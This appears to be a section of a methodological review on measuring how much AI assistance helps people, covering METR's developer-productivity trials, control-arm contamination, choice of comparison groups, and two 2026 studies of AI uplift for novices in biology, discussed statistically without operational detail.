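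Researchers can't check a proxy population against real attackers, but they can vary features they suspect matter, for example by giving some participants in both arms twice as long or a large bonus for finishing. If the uplift hardly changes, it is more reasonable to apply the result to people with other motives and more time. If it changes a lot, a single figure from paid volunteers is weak evidence of the uplift attackers would get.

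Simulated participants are cheaper than real ones, but they were a poor substitute in the one direct test covered here. Bean and colleagues had language models play the patients in 300 conversations with the same medical chatbots. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real participants did. How well they did on a scenario also did not predict how well people did on it.

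### Novices or experts?

Critics argue that novice studies test the wrong people. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a good answer, so they should benefit from a new model first. A developer who waits until novices succeed would notice the danger late. Some past attackers were also highly trained. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, and a senior biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States.

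Defenders reply that there are far more novices than experts. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill on a massive scale if they could. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the roughly 200,000 Americans with a doctorate in biology.

But the threat also depends on how much AI raises each person's chance of success. If it raised a novice's chance from 0.01% to 0.02%, the 300 novices would add 0.03 successful attacks. If it raised an expert's chance from 10% to 30%, the 0.2 experts would add 0.04. These percentages are invented, and a modest change in any of them would reverse which group adds more. The calculation also assumes that experts and novices are equally likely to want to attack, which nobody has established. The larger number of novices is therefore a good reason not to ignore them, but it doesn't show that they matter more than experts.

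Novice studies also provide a baseline for how well untrained people do without AI. Experts disagreed about what that baseline would be for laboratory work before the 2025 biology trial. In that trial, 6.6% of the novices who had only the internet completed the core tasks, while the median forecaster had expected 12%. That figure will make future trials easier to interpret.

The largest gains may go to people between novice and specialist. Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with basic university training in biology may benefit more than a novice, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. They expect specialists to gain mostly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Riedl and Weidmann found instead that the weakest solo performers gained most, but their participants answered separate multiple-choice questions, whereas laboratory work is a long chain of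 steps.

Suppose a protocol has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and the outcome of each is independent of the others. AI raises a novice's chance at each step from 50% to 70%, and a trained person's from 80% to 95%.

| | Uplift at each step | Whole protocol without AI | Whole protocol with AI | Uplift for the whole protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 20 points | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.7 points |
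| Trained person | 15 points | 10.7% | 59.9% | 49.2 points |

The novice gains more at each step, but the trained person gains far more over the whole protocol. Researchers could therefore conclude that novices are the main concern if they score single steps, and the opposite if they score finished protocols, so misuse studies should report both.

Experts are harder to study because they are scarce and differ widely in experience. In a crossover design, each expert does one task with AI and a different but equally difficult task without it, and half of them start with AI. Comparing each expert with themselves removes much of the variation between experts. If experts' scores on the two tasks correlate at 0.7, a crossover study with 20 experts is about as precise as an ordinary two-arm trial with 133. This only works if the tasks are comparable and experts don't carry over what they learned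 from the AI to the task without it.

A developer needs both expert and novice trials because they measure different things. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting uplift separately for each relevant group instead of extrapolating from one group to the others.

### Selecting for skill, or teaching it

The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed handle differences in AI literacy in several ways. Some test for it during recruitment and exclude people who don't meet the standard. Others stratify, sorting people by experience and then randomly assigning those in each group to an arm. Random assignment alone balances AI literacy on average, but stratifying prevents the arms of a small trial from differing by chance.

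Both methods need a good measure of AI literacy. Researchers can easily ask how often someone uses a chatbot, but the answer may be a poor measure of how well they use it. A short practice task with AI, on a subject unrelated to the trial, would probably measure this better.

Stratifying also lets researchers estimate uplift for each group, but those estimates are imprecise. Researchers need four times as many participants to measure the difference in uplift between two equally large groups as precisely as the overall uplift. In the kidney trial, about 40% of clinicians had never used a language model. Bentegeac and colleagues found no significant difference in uplift by how often people used one, by specialty or by experience, but they acknowledge that their trial was too small to rule one out. If the sample includes enough people of each kind, researchers can reweight the results to match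 another population.

Training participants raises their skill directly. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, every doctor completed 20 hours of AI training, according to LUMS, the university whose researchers led the trial. The researchers then randomly assigned the doctors to GPT-4o plus conventional resources or to conventional resources alone. Among the 58 who finished, those with GPT-4o scored 27.5 points higher after statistical adjustment.

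The trial in Pakistan can't show what the training added, because both arms had it. American doctors in the trial by Goh and colleagues gained only 2 points from GPT-4, but training may not explain the difference. The trials also used different models and populations, and the controls in Pakistan scored 42.6%, compared with 74% in the earlier trial, so they had much more room to improve. To measure the effect of the training, researchers would need to randomly assign it as well as the AI. The table illustrates this design with the invented trial of laboratory plans from earlier sections.

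| | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54 | 62 | 8 points |
| Training | 55 | 69 | 14 points |

Training participants changes which effect the study estimates. The 8-point figure is the effect of AI on today's users, and the 14-point figure is its effect on users with that training. If researchers trained only the treatment arm, they would get 15 points (69 − 54), which combines the effect of AI with whatever the training taught people about the task.

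Even trained participants may miss much of what a model can do. In the 2025 biology trial, participants had a four-hour training session, but 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image. The models could have commented on a photograph of their cells. Showing participants how to use the model with the actual lab equipment might have helped more than general advice on prompting.

Researchers can also recruit practised users, who may have learned tricks that no short course covers. They should randomly assign these users to work with or without AI rather than compare them with ordinary controls, because people who use AI every day may also be younger, better educated or more interested in the task. Practised users may also have lost some of their unassisted skill, which can inflate their uplift. To check for this, researchers should compare practised users' scores without AI to the unassisted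 scores of people who have similar subject expertise but rarely use AI.

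## What happens when the comparison group already relies on AI?

Experienced AI users are also the least willing to join a control arm, because many no longer want to work without AI. In METR's first experiment with software developers, in early 2025, participants agreed to do about half of their tasks without AI. In its second, later that year, so many developers refused, or withheld the tasks they least wanted to do without AI, that METR stopped trusting its estimate.

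### The first experiment

The first experiment is the trial that Vella and Blincoe cite, in which developers were slower with AI but thought they had been faster. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

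Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, task by task, whether to allow AI. When they allowed it, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

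Listing the tasks first solves a problem with several earlier field studies, which counted lines of code or submitted changes. AI can inflate those counts by writing longer code or splitting work into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues instead estimated the effect on the time a given task took:

log(time) = α + β·AI + δ·log(forecast time without AI) + error

AI is 1 if the researchers allowed AI on the task and 0 if they didn't, and e^β − 1 is the percentage change in time. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw average times differed by 34%, but chance had assigned slightly harder tasks to the AI condition, and the 19% estimate uses the forecasts to adjust for that.

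Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting a 39% cut and 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers' final estimate implies 80 minutes with it, while the measured effect implies 119. The developers misjudged the effect of AI even though they were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times.

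AI was optional, so developers could have stopped using it if they noticed it was slowing them down. Becker and colleagues think they kept using it because of their optimism about it, one of five factors for which the study found evidence out of 21 possible reasons for the slowdown. The five also included the developers' deep knowledge of their own code and the AI's unreliability. Developers accepted less than 44% of its suggestions. Some may also have accepted slower work because it felt easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study.

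Several checks support the main result. The developers reported their own times, but on tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured from the recordings and 24% from the developers' reports. Among developers who finished all their assigned tasks, it was 21%. The evidence on whether practice with Cursor helps is much weaker. The only developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to be faster with AI. After publication, a second developer reported having had over 100 hours, and adding that person's tasks moved the estimate for experienced users from a 25% speed-up to roughly zero.

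One participant later objected to how people were likely to generalise from the study. This developer had withheld from the study tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large, open-ended ones that were hard to define in advance. The developer also found a continuing slowdown hard to believe because the models had improved so much within a few months, but accepted that the result was a reason to be less sure of this.

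Another participant found the slowdown plausible. They had made many false starts when working with AI, but had given their full attention to tasks without it, partly because the screen recording discouraged distraction. However, they had worked on one task at a time, and thought running several AI agents at once would be a better way to save time.

The objection about withheld tasks is the most serious, because it suggests that the problem METR found later was already present. Becker and colleagues heard no such concerns while recruiting, but after the study one developer said they would probably not take part again because they didn't want to do half their work without AI.

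### The second experiment

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment with the same basic design, which METR began in August 2025. It involved 57 developers, 10 of them from the first experiment, and more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. By then, many developers were using agents such as Claude Code, which can carry out many steps without supervision.

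| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later results rules out an effect of zero. But if the two estimates were independent and the true effect hadn't changed, a difference as large as the one between +19% and −18% would arise only about one time in 40. The AI had changed between the two estimates, but so had the pay and the choice of tasks, and six of the original developers didn't return.

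METR (2026) called the new data an unreliable guide to AI's effect, mainly because of who took part and what they worked on. More developers declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. Another avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand.

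METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. This probably contributed to the rise in refusals, since some people might put up with slower work for $150 but not for $50, although METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

Some developers were less likely to finish tasks once they learned that they couldn't use AI on them, and one finished none of these tasks. This can bias the study's comparison, because if developers abandon the hardest tasks in the no-AI condition, the remaining ones are easier and AI looks less useful than it is.

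Agents also made time hard to measure. Suppose a task would take 45 minutes without AI. With an agent it takes an hour, but the developer spends only 20 minutes on it and works on something else for the other 40. The task takes 33% longer but uses 56% less of the developer's time. A developer who reports something in between, or changes how they count time from one task to the next, adds an error that could overstate or understate the benefit of AI.

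### How missing tasks change the result

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30. The average saving is:

(70 × 5% + 30 × 60%) ÷ 100 = 21.5%

If the developer withholds 20 of the 30 tasks that benefit most, the study covers only 80 tasks:

(70 × 5% + 10 × 60%) ÷ 80 = 11.9%

The study finds little more than half the real saving, even though the random assignment worked. Its 11.9% estimate is correct for the 80 tasks the developer submitted but too low for all 100.

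The bias can be larger when measured in hours. If the 30 tasks that benefit most take four hours each and the others take one, AI saves about 40% of the total time, but the study would find 25%.

People missing from the study have a similar effect. METR therefore considers its estimates a probable lower bound on the time AI saves these developers. That conclusion also assumes that AI would have saved more time on the tasks developers withheld, which were the ones where they expected it to help most. In the first experiment, such expectations were wrong on average. If they were unrelated to the real savings, withholding tasks would make the sample smaller but not bias it.

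An outside reanalysis of METR's published data suggests that developers' expectations somewhat predict how much AI speeds up their work. It estimated a 6% speed-up overall, with 12% on tasks that developers had expected to take at least an hour longer without AI and 5% on the rest. In a separate statistical model, the developer who benefited most had an estimated speed-up of 25%. When the analyst assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing from the data and resembled the most favourable cases in it, the overall estimate rose to 20%.

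These figures are rough. The analyst chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger contrast, and reported no margins of error. Assuming that half the tasks were missing is also generous, because METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld at least one task, and the share of tasks they withheld could be much smaller. But the calculation can't account for missing tasks that differ greatly from any in the data. Cutting a task from 20 hours to two, for example, saves 90% of the time, far more than any saving the reanalysis found.

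### What METR has tried since

METR listed six other ways to study the question, including shorter and better-paid experiments, questionnaires, and assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. With the last design, developers would have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but more would probably refuse to join because they might lose AI for all their work.

Questionnaires avoid refusals because nobody has to give up AI. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier experiment. The median respondent estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, although the developers in METR's trial that spring were slower with AI.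 The two groups did different work, so both results could be right.

METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain in value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. In its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's internal survey of AI use provided little evidence about risk. It cited the survey's sample size and framing, and METR's own evidence that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

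Speed and value differ partly because AI changes what people choose to do. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day and, without AI, writes four documents and four code changes, each taking an hour. With AI, a code change takes half an hour, and the engineer writes four documents and eight code changes.

| Work to compare | Time without AI | Time with AI | Gain in speed |
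|---|---|---|---|
| The old workload, 4 documents and 4 code changes | 8 hours | 6 hours | 33% |
| The new workload, 4 documents and 8 code changes | 12 hours | 8 hours | 50% |

Measuring the gain on the old workload understates the benefit because it leaves out the chance to do more of the work AI speeds up. Measuring it on the new workload overstates the benefit because the engineer wouldn't have spent 12 hours producing the same output without AI. The gain in value lies between the two. If value is the square root of documents times code changes, the gain is √32 ÷ √16, or 41%. If AI cuts the time for a code change from five hours to one, the gain is 67% on the old workload, 124% in value, and 200% on the new workload.

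This ordering holds only if people know how much AI helps them and divide their time accordingly, and the first experiment gives reason to doubt that they do. METR thinks the tasks in its two trials fell somewhere between the old and new workloads, because developers chose them knowing they might or might not get AI.

Estimates based on records of AI use have the same problem as the 50% figure. In a February 2026 analysis in its *Notes*, METR uses 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from its own technical staff to find an upper bound on the gains. Epoch AI, a research group, also calls its estimate of engineers' time savings an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

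METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) assesses a whole company instead of individual workers. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the analysis. No comparison group exists for a company, so the 80% figure depends on METR's judgement about other possible causes. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

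METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 comes closest to replacing the old trials. METR gave everyone the same task and an AI, so participants couldn't withhold unsuitable tasks and didn't have to work without AI. But like any comparison of two models, the pilot can't measure the effect of having AI versus not having it.

### When controls use AI anyway

People who dislike working without AI may also join the control arm and use it secretly. This is called contamination, and it usually brings the two arms closer together. Suppose 30% of people succeed at a task with AI and 15% without it, a true difference of 15 points. If a fifth of the controls use AI and benefit as much as the treatment arm, the control arm's success rate becomes:

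0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 30% = 18%

The measured difference is then 12 points instead of 15, and the risk ratio falls from 2 to 1.7. A trial would also need about 195 people per arm instead of 118 for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

Researchers can correct for this if they know how many people in each arm used AI:

corrected effect = difference in success rates ÷ difference in AI use

In this example, everyone in the treatment arm and 20% of the controls used AI, so the corrected effect is 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 points. The same formula works when some people in the treatment arm don't use AI. If 10% of them ignore it, the treatment arm's success rate falls to 28.5%, and the corrected effect is 10.5 ÷ 0.7, which is still 15 points.

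The correction assumes that assignment affects success only through AI use, which is false if controls do worse because they are discouraged about not getting AI. It also assumes that nobody uses AI just because researchers told them not to, and that researchers measure use accurately. If only half of the contaminated controls admit using AI, the formula gives 12 ÷ 0.9, or 13.3 points. Controls may also use a weaker model than the one in the trial. If that model raises their success rate to only 25%, the measured difference is 13 points and the formula gives 16.3, which is too high.

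Even when these conditions hold, the corrected effect applies only to people whose AI use depended on their assignment. Those who would use AI in either arm may benefit more than the rest. Suppose AI raises success from 15% to 50% for a keen fifth of participants and from 15% to 25% for everyone else. On average, AI raises success by 15 points, to 30%, but if the keen fifth use AI in both arms, the measured difference is 8 points. Dividing by 0.8 gives 10 points, which is the correct effect for the other four fifths but 5 points below the average for all participants.

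In METR's first experiment, the estimated slowdown from AI, once corrected for actual use, depends on what counts as use. Becker and colleagues found that developers used AI in three of 54 recorded tasks without AI access, at least once apparently by accident. In 16.4% of the recorded tasks where developers could use AI, they didn't prompt a model. AI use therefore differed by about 78 percentage points between the conditions. Applying the formula on the logarithmic scale of METR's regression raises the slowdown from 19% to about 25%, with an interval from roughly 3% to 53%. But developers had AI autocomplete running on the vast majority of tasks where they could use AI. If we counted autocomplete as use on all the tasks where AI was allowed, the corrected slowdown would be only about 20%.

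The correction stops being useful when nearly everyone uses AI. If 95% of the treatment arm and 85% of the controls use it, researchers have to divide the difference in outcomes by 0.1, which multiplies both the estimate and its margin of error by ten. Small errors in measuring use would also change the estimate a lot. It makes more sense to block AI for controls, as the 2025 biology trial did, or to accept that controls have AI and choose which one they get.

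### Choosing the comparison

A ban on AI is also hard to define. In METR's first experiment, developers in the no-AI condition could use search engines, some of which use AI behind the scenes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites a definition of uplift as the effect of a model relative to "status quo tools (e.g. internet search)". Comparing a model with internet search was once nearly the same as comparing it with no AI, but it isn't when the search engine shows an AI-generated answer above the links. If researchers turn those answers off, they are comparing the model with a tool that fewer and fewer people use. If they leave them on, a later trial may find less uplift only because search has improved.

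The table shows four possible comparisons for a hypothetical model with which 30% of people succeed at a task. The last column gives the approximate number of people needed per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Control arm has | Success rate of controls | Uplift | Question it answers | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 15% | 15 points | How much can AI add to what people do unaided? | 120 |
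| Ordinary search, including AI answers | 20% | 10 points | What does someone gain by using this model instead of just searching? | 290 |
| The best freely downloadable model | 24% | 6 points | What would restricting access to this model prevent? | 850 |
| The same company's model from last year | 27% | 3 points | What does the upgrade add? | 3,500 |

A government preparing for misuse of AI in general needs the 15-point gain over no AI, because it has to deal with everything AI makes possible. The 6-point gain over the downloadable model is more useful to a company deciding whether to restrict a new model, because a determined misuser who is denied the new model can still use the downloadable one, and no company can recall a model that people have already copied. The control group must get as much help using the downloadable model as the treatment group gets using the new one. Otherwise,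 the difference partly reflects better instructions or a smoother interface.

The relevant gain for an employer whose staff already have last year's model is 3 points. A trial that takes AI away from half of those staff measures what they would lose without it. That loss may be larger than what they first gained from AI, because some may have become less skilled at working without it, like the programmer whose score without AI fell from 60 to 50.

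Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a large cumulative change. Suppose a company accepts any uplift below 5 points, and each of five releases adds 4 points over the last. Every release passes, although the fifth is 20 points better than the starting model. Comparing each release with a fixed reference point, such as the success rate of people without AI on the same task, would show the total increase, provided new participants resemble the original ones.

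A new model can look safer in a comparison with downloadable models only because the downloadable models have improved. If next year's best downloadable model raises the comparison group's success rate from 24% to 29%, the new model's uplift falls from 6 percentage points to 1. Restricting the new model would then prevent very little, but people with either model would still succeed about twice as often as people without AI.

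## Why did two studies of AI help in biology reach opposite results?

In February 2026, two teams published studies in which novices worked on biology tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI. Both teams offered many of the same mid-2025 models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the 2025 biology trial mentioned in earlier sections, tested laboratory work and found no significant benefit. Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested computer-based tasks and reported that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate.

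The results conflict less than these headlines suggest. The laboratory trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and 4.16 is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the gain in accuracy. But the results still differ after allowing for both.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The laboratory trial randomly assigned 153 people from the Boston area, 77 to AI and 76 to the control arm. Most were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers told them what to produce but not how, so they had to work out which methods, equipment and materials to use. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid (a warm-up), growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the cell, DNA and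 virus tasks, together called the "core sequence".

All participants took a four-hour general course in using AI before random assignment. They worked on laptops and phones that the study provided. For the controls, the researchers blocked AI tools, including AI answers in search engines, on both the devices and the network. When asked at the end, two controls admitted using AI once and two occasionally, while seven gave no answer. Excluding those four didn't change any conclusion. Even if the other seven had used AI now and then, contamination on this scale could hide only a small part of a real effect.

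The two couriers who collected the samples played no part in judging them, and staff assessed samples from both arms in mixed batches. The researchers lowered the pass mark for the virus task after the trial had ended, but because of this blinding they didn't yet know who had been in which arm, so they couldn't have chosen a mark that favoured either arm.

Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives each task's success rates in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The risk ratios and their 95% confidence intervals come from the full paper.

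| Task | Without AI | With AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

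The P value for the core sequence was 0.759. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time.

The cell task came closest to a significant gain. Participants with AI also succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, a significant difference. However, attendance came after random assignment, so randomization only partly protects this comparison from bias.

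The researchers also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI arm completed each step but one. These results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so an early lead can persist through a whole task. A statistical model that accounts for this order put the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, which is encouraging but not conclusive.

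Between weeks 2 and 8, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while controls became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout, so the AI users were probably reacting to the models and not just getting tired of hard work. People who lack a tool may also be poor judges of what it would do for them.

### Questions on a screen

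Zhang and colleagues studied 57 participants. Ten people, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one longer coding or planning task. The two groups together covered eight sets of tasks. Most written questions had a 90-minute limit, and the longest task allowed 13 hours.

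The ten people who answered written questions alternated between working with and without AI, so each person served as their own comparison, as in a crossover study. But alternating isn't random assignment, because participants can know which condition comes next. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two studies, calls both of them randomized trials, but in Zhang's study only the 47 people who did the longer tasks were randomly assigned.

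Alternating between working with and without AI can also bias the result in either direction. People may learn some biology from the AI and use it on their next question without AI, which would make the uplift look too small. Or they may lose patience when they have to work without AI again, which would make the uplift look too large. The study's allocation plan implies about 400 written answers, all from the same ten people, which is much weaker evidence about novices in general than 400 answers from 400 people would be.

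The study paid $28 an hour for the written tasks and $50 for the coding tasks, with no reward for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that participants therefore had little reason to cheat, and most of those doing the written tasks were staff working in person. This seems plausible, and secret AI use in the control group would have shrunk the measured uplift anyway. Effort is the bigger problem, because participants could stop a task if they had made no progress since their last half-hourly report. Without a reward for correct answers, those working without AI had little reason to persist with a question that seemed hopeless, so part of the gain may have come from AI users trying for longer.

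Participants with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. On a virology troubleshooting test, the average score was 28% with AI and 5% without. On a test about working with human pathogens, it was 41% with AI and 10% without. Novices with AI also beat experts who used the internet but not AI, who scored 22% and 31% on these two tests. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90.

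On the eighth set, a 13-hour planning exercise, participants scored 53% with AI and 58% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had given everyone the main scientific paper on the subject. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI had less to add because participants could read this paper instead of searching for information. Participants' instructions also lacked a required section, so the researchers had to drop some of the scoring criteria. This one set is weak evidence, but it suggests that part of AI's benefit on the other sets came from finding information that participants without AI couldn't find.

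### Both results on the same scale

Zhang and colleagues report overall accuracy of about 5% without AI and over 17% with it. The odds of a correct answer are about 0.05 at 5% accuracy and 0.22 at 18%, an odds ratio of roughly 4.2. Dividing the percentages themselves gives a risk ratio of about 3.5. A reader who takes "4.16 times more accurate" literally would expect accuracy of about 21% with AI. Chan and colleagues repeat the phrase in their review, next to the laboratory result.

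The table shows both studies on three scales.

| | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-based tasks, all sets | about 5% | over 17% | about 12 points | about 3.5 | 4.16 |
| Laboratory, growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 points | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| Laboratory, core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 | 0.78 |

In percentage points, the gain on the cell task was slightly larger than the average gain on the computer-based tasks. The ratios look so different mainly because 55% of the controls could grow cells, a rate that can't double, while very few could answer the written questions. Someone who compared only percentage points could conclude that AI helped about as much with growing cells as with answering questions, although the estimate for the cell task is much less certain (95% interval: −1.8 to +28.1 points).

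The results for the core sequence and the computer-based tasks differ whichever scale is used, because their starting rates were similar, at 6.6% and 5%. Success rose to over 17% on the computer-based tasks but didn't rise at all on the core sequence.

### When nearly everyone fails

Only nine of the 153 people in the laboratory trial completed the core sequence, five without AI and four with it. This is a floor effect, in which a study loses information because nearly everyone in both arms fails the task. Someone who almost finished the sequence counts the same as someone who never started. Two more successes in the AI arm would have changed the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

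The earlier pilot described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* had the opposite problem. Most of its controls succeeded, which left little room to detect a benefit from AI. A task with a moderate success rate, such as growing cells, makes it possible to detect both improvement and harm.

Active Site explains the low rate by saying that the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances of completing each one. That would be true if the tasks were unrelated, but then we would expect at most about two people per arm to complete all three. Five did in the control arm and four in the AI arm, so success seems to have been concentrated among a few unusually capable people. The trial's main outcome therefore depended heavily on which arm those people happened to join.

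The researchers had expected far more successes. They planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and chose a sample large enough to detect that difference 90% of the time. They predicted the controls' success rate on the cell task almost exactly, at 53%. But they expected 58.5% of controls to assemble the DNA and 42% to produce the virus, and only 18% and 12% did.

Other people's forecasts were also too high. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). The median forecast for the AI arm's success rate was 27%, about five times the actual rate. The 17 virology experts were the furthest off, with a median of 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, expected 16%. Pilot tests with novices would probably have been a better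 guide than these forecasts, if the pilots were large enough to show how rare success was.

With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance (its statistical power) of detecting an odds ratio of 2, or a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. For an odds ratio of 3, or a rise to about 17%, the power was 73%.

Low power can explain why the trial did not detect a modest benefit, but it doesn't explain the whole gap between the two studies. If AI had multiplied the completion rate for the core sequence by 3.5, as it multiplied accuracy on the computer-based tasks, about 18 people in the AI arm would have finished instead of four. A trial of this size would detect an effect that large nearly nine times in ten.

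Floor effects can't explain the difference between the studies by themselves either, because Zhang's controls also had very low scores. Many of the study's written questions required participants to pick out every correct statement from a list. Marking five statements true or false at random gets all five right 3% of the time, so controls who scored 5% on the virology test barely beat guessing. On one of the three coding tasks, nobody in either group scored above zero. Most of the tasks were still informative because AI raised scores well above the floor, and because the study averaged over hundreds of answers instead of relying on one pass-or-fail result per person.

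### Manual skill or bad advice?

Chan and colleagues suggest that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. *From Protocol to Pipette* makes a similar argument based on tacit knowledge, or skills that people learn by doing and can't easily put into words. Chatbot text may be a poor way to teach someone to keep equipment sterile or recognise unhealthy cells. This explanation fits a finding from the laboratory trial, in which participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

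Research by professionals seems to show a similar divide. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory. These scientists already have the manual skills that novices lack, so the difference may have another cause, such as the time cells take to grow, which better planning doesn't shorten.

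The results for individual laboratory tasks don't fit the manual-skill explanation well. If manual skill were the only obstacle, AI should have helped more with assembling DNA than with growing cells, because assembling DNA involves more desk work, such as choosing the right pieces and checking sequences. But it was the only task on which the AI arm had a lower success rate than the controls. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends heavily on technique, yet more than half of the controls managed it, and the AI arm did better still. The intervals for the two tasks overlap widely, so the pattern could be due to chance.

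The participants' conversations with the models further support a different explanation. On the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the controls did, but were no quicker to request the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude from the same conversations that tacit knowledge was probably not the only barrier.

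The same weakness matters less in a written test. Models working alone scored 49% on Zhang's test of molecular biology and 61% on a broader test of practical research skills. A novice who would otherwise get one question in 20 right can gain a lot from a model that is right half the time, because each question counts separately. In a laboratory, one wrong choice of material can ruin every later step. Participants could retry as often as they liked, but each failure used up some of their eight weeks.

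Neither study can separate the effect of bad advice from the effect of poor manual skill, because everyone in the laboratory had to carry out the advice themselves. Researchers could separate the two by giving a randomly chosen group of participants expert-checked instructions. If many of them still failed, lack of skill would be the main obstacle. Researchers could also ask novices to plan a harmless task, some with AI and some without, and then ask trained technicians to carry out the plans. *From Protocol to Pipette* notes that this combination, in which a novice plans and trained staff or automated equipment does the work, is still largely unstudied.

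### How realistic were the tasks?

A written question states the problem and usually includes the facts needed to solve it. In the lab, people have to notice that something is wrong, decide which details matter, and describe them to the model. Members of the public in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues had the same difficulty when they left out symptoms. Written tests can therefore overstate how much a model would help a novice with a real experiment.

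Some developers are trying to make such tests more realistic. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because charts and images selected for scientific papers may lack the ambiguity of everyday laboratory results. The benchmark tests AI agents working alone, so it can show whether a model understands messy evidence but not whether a novice would know to provide it.

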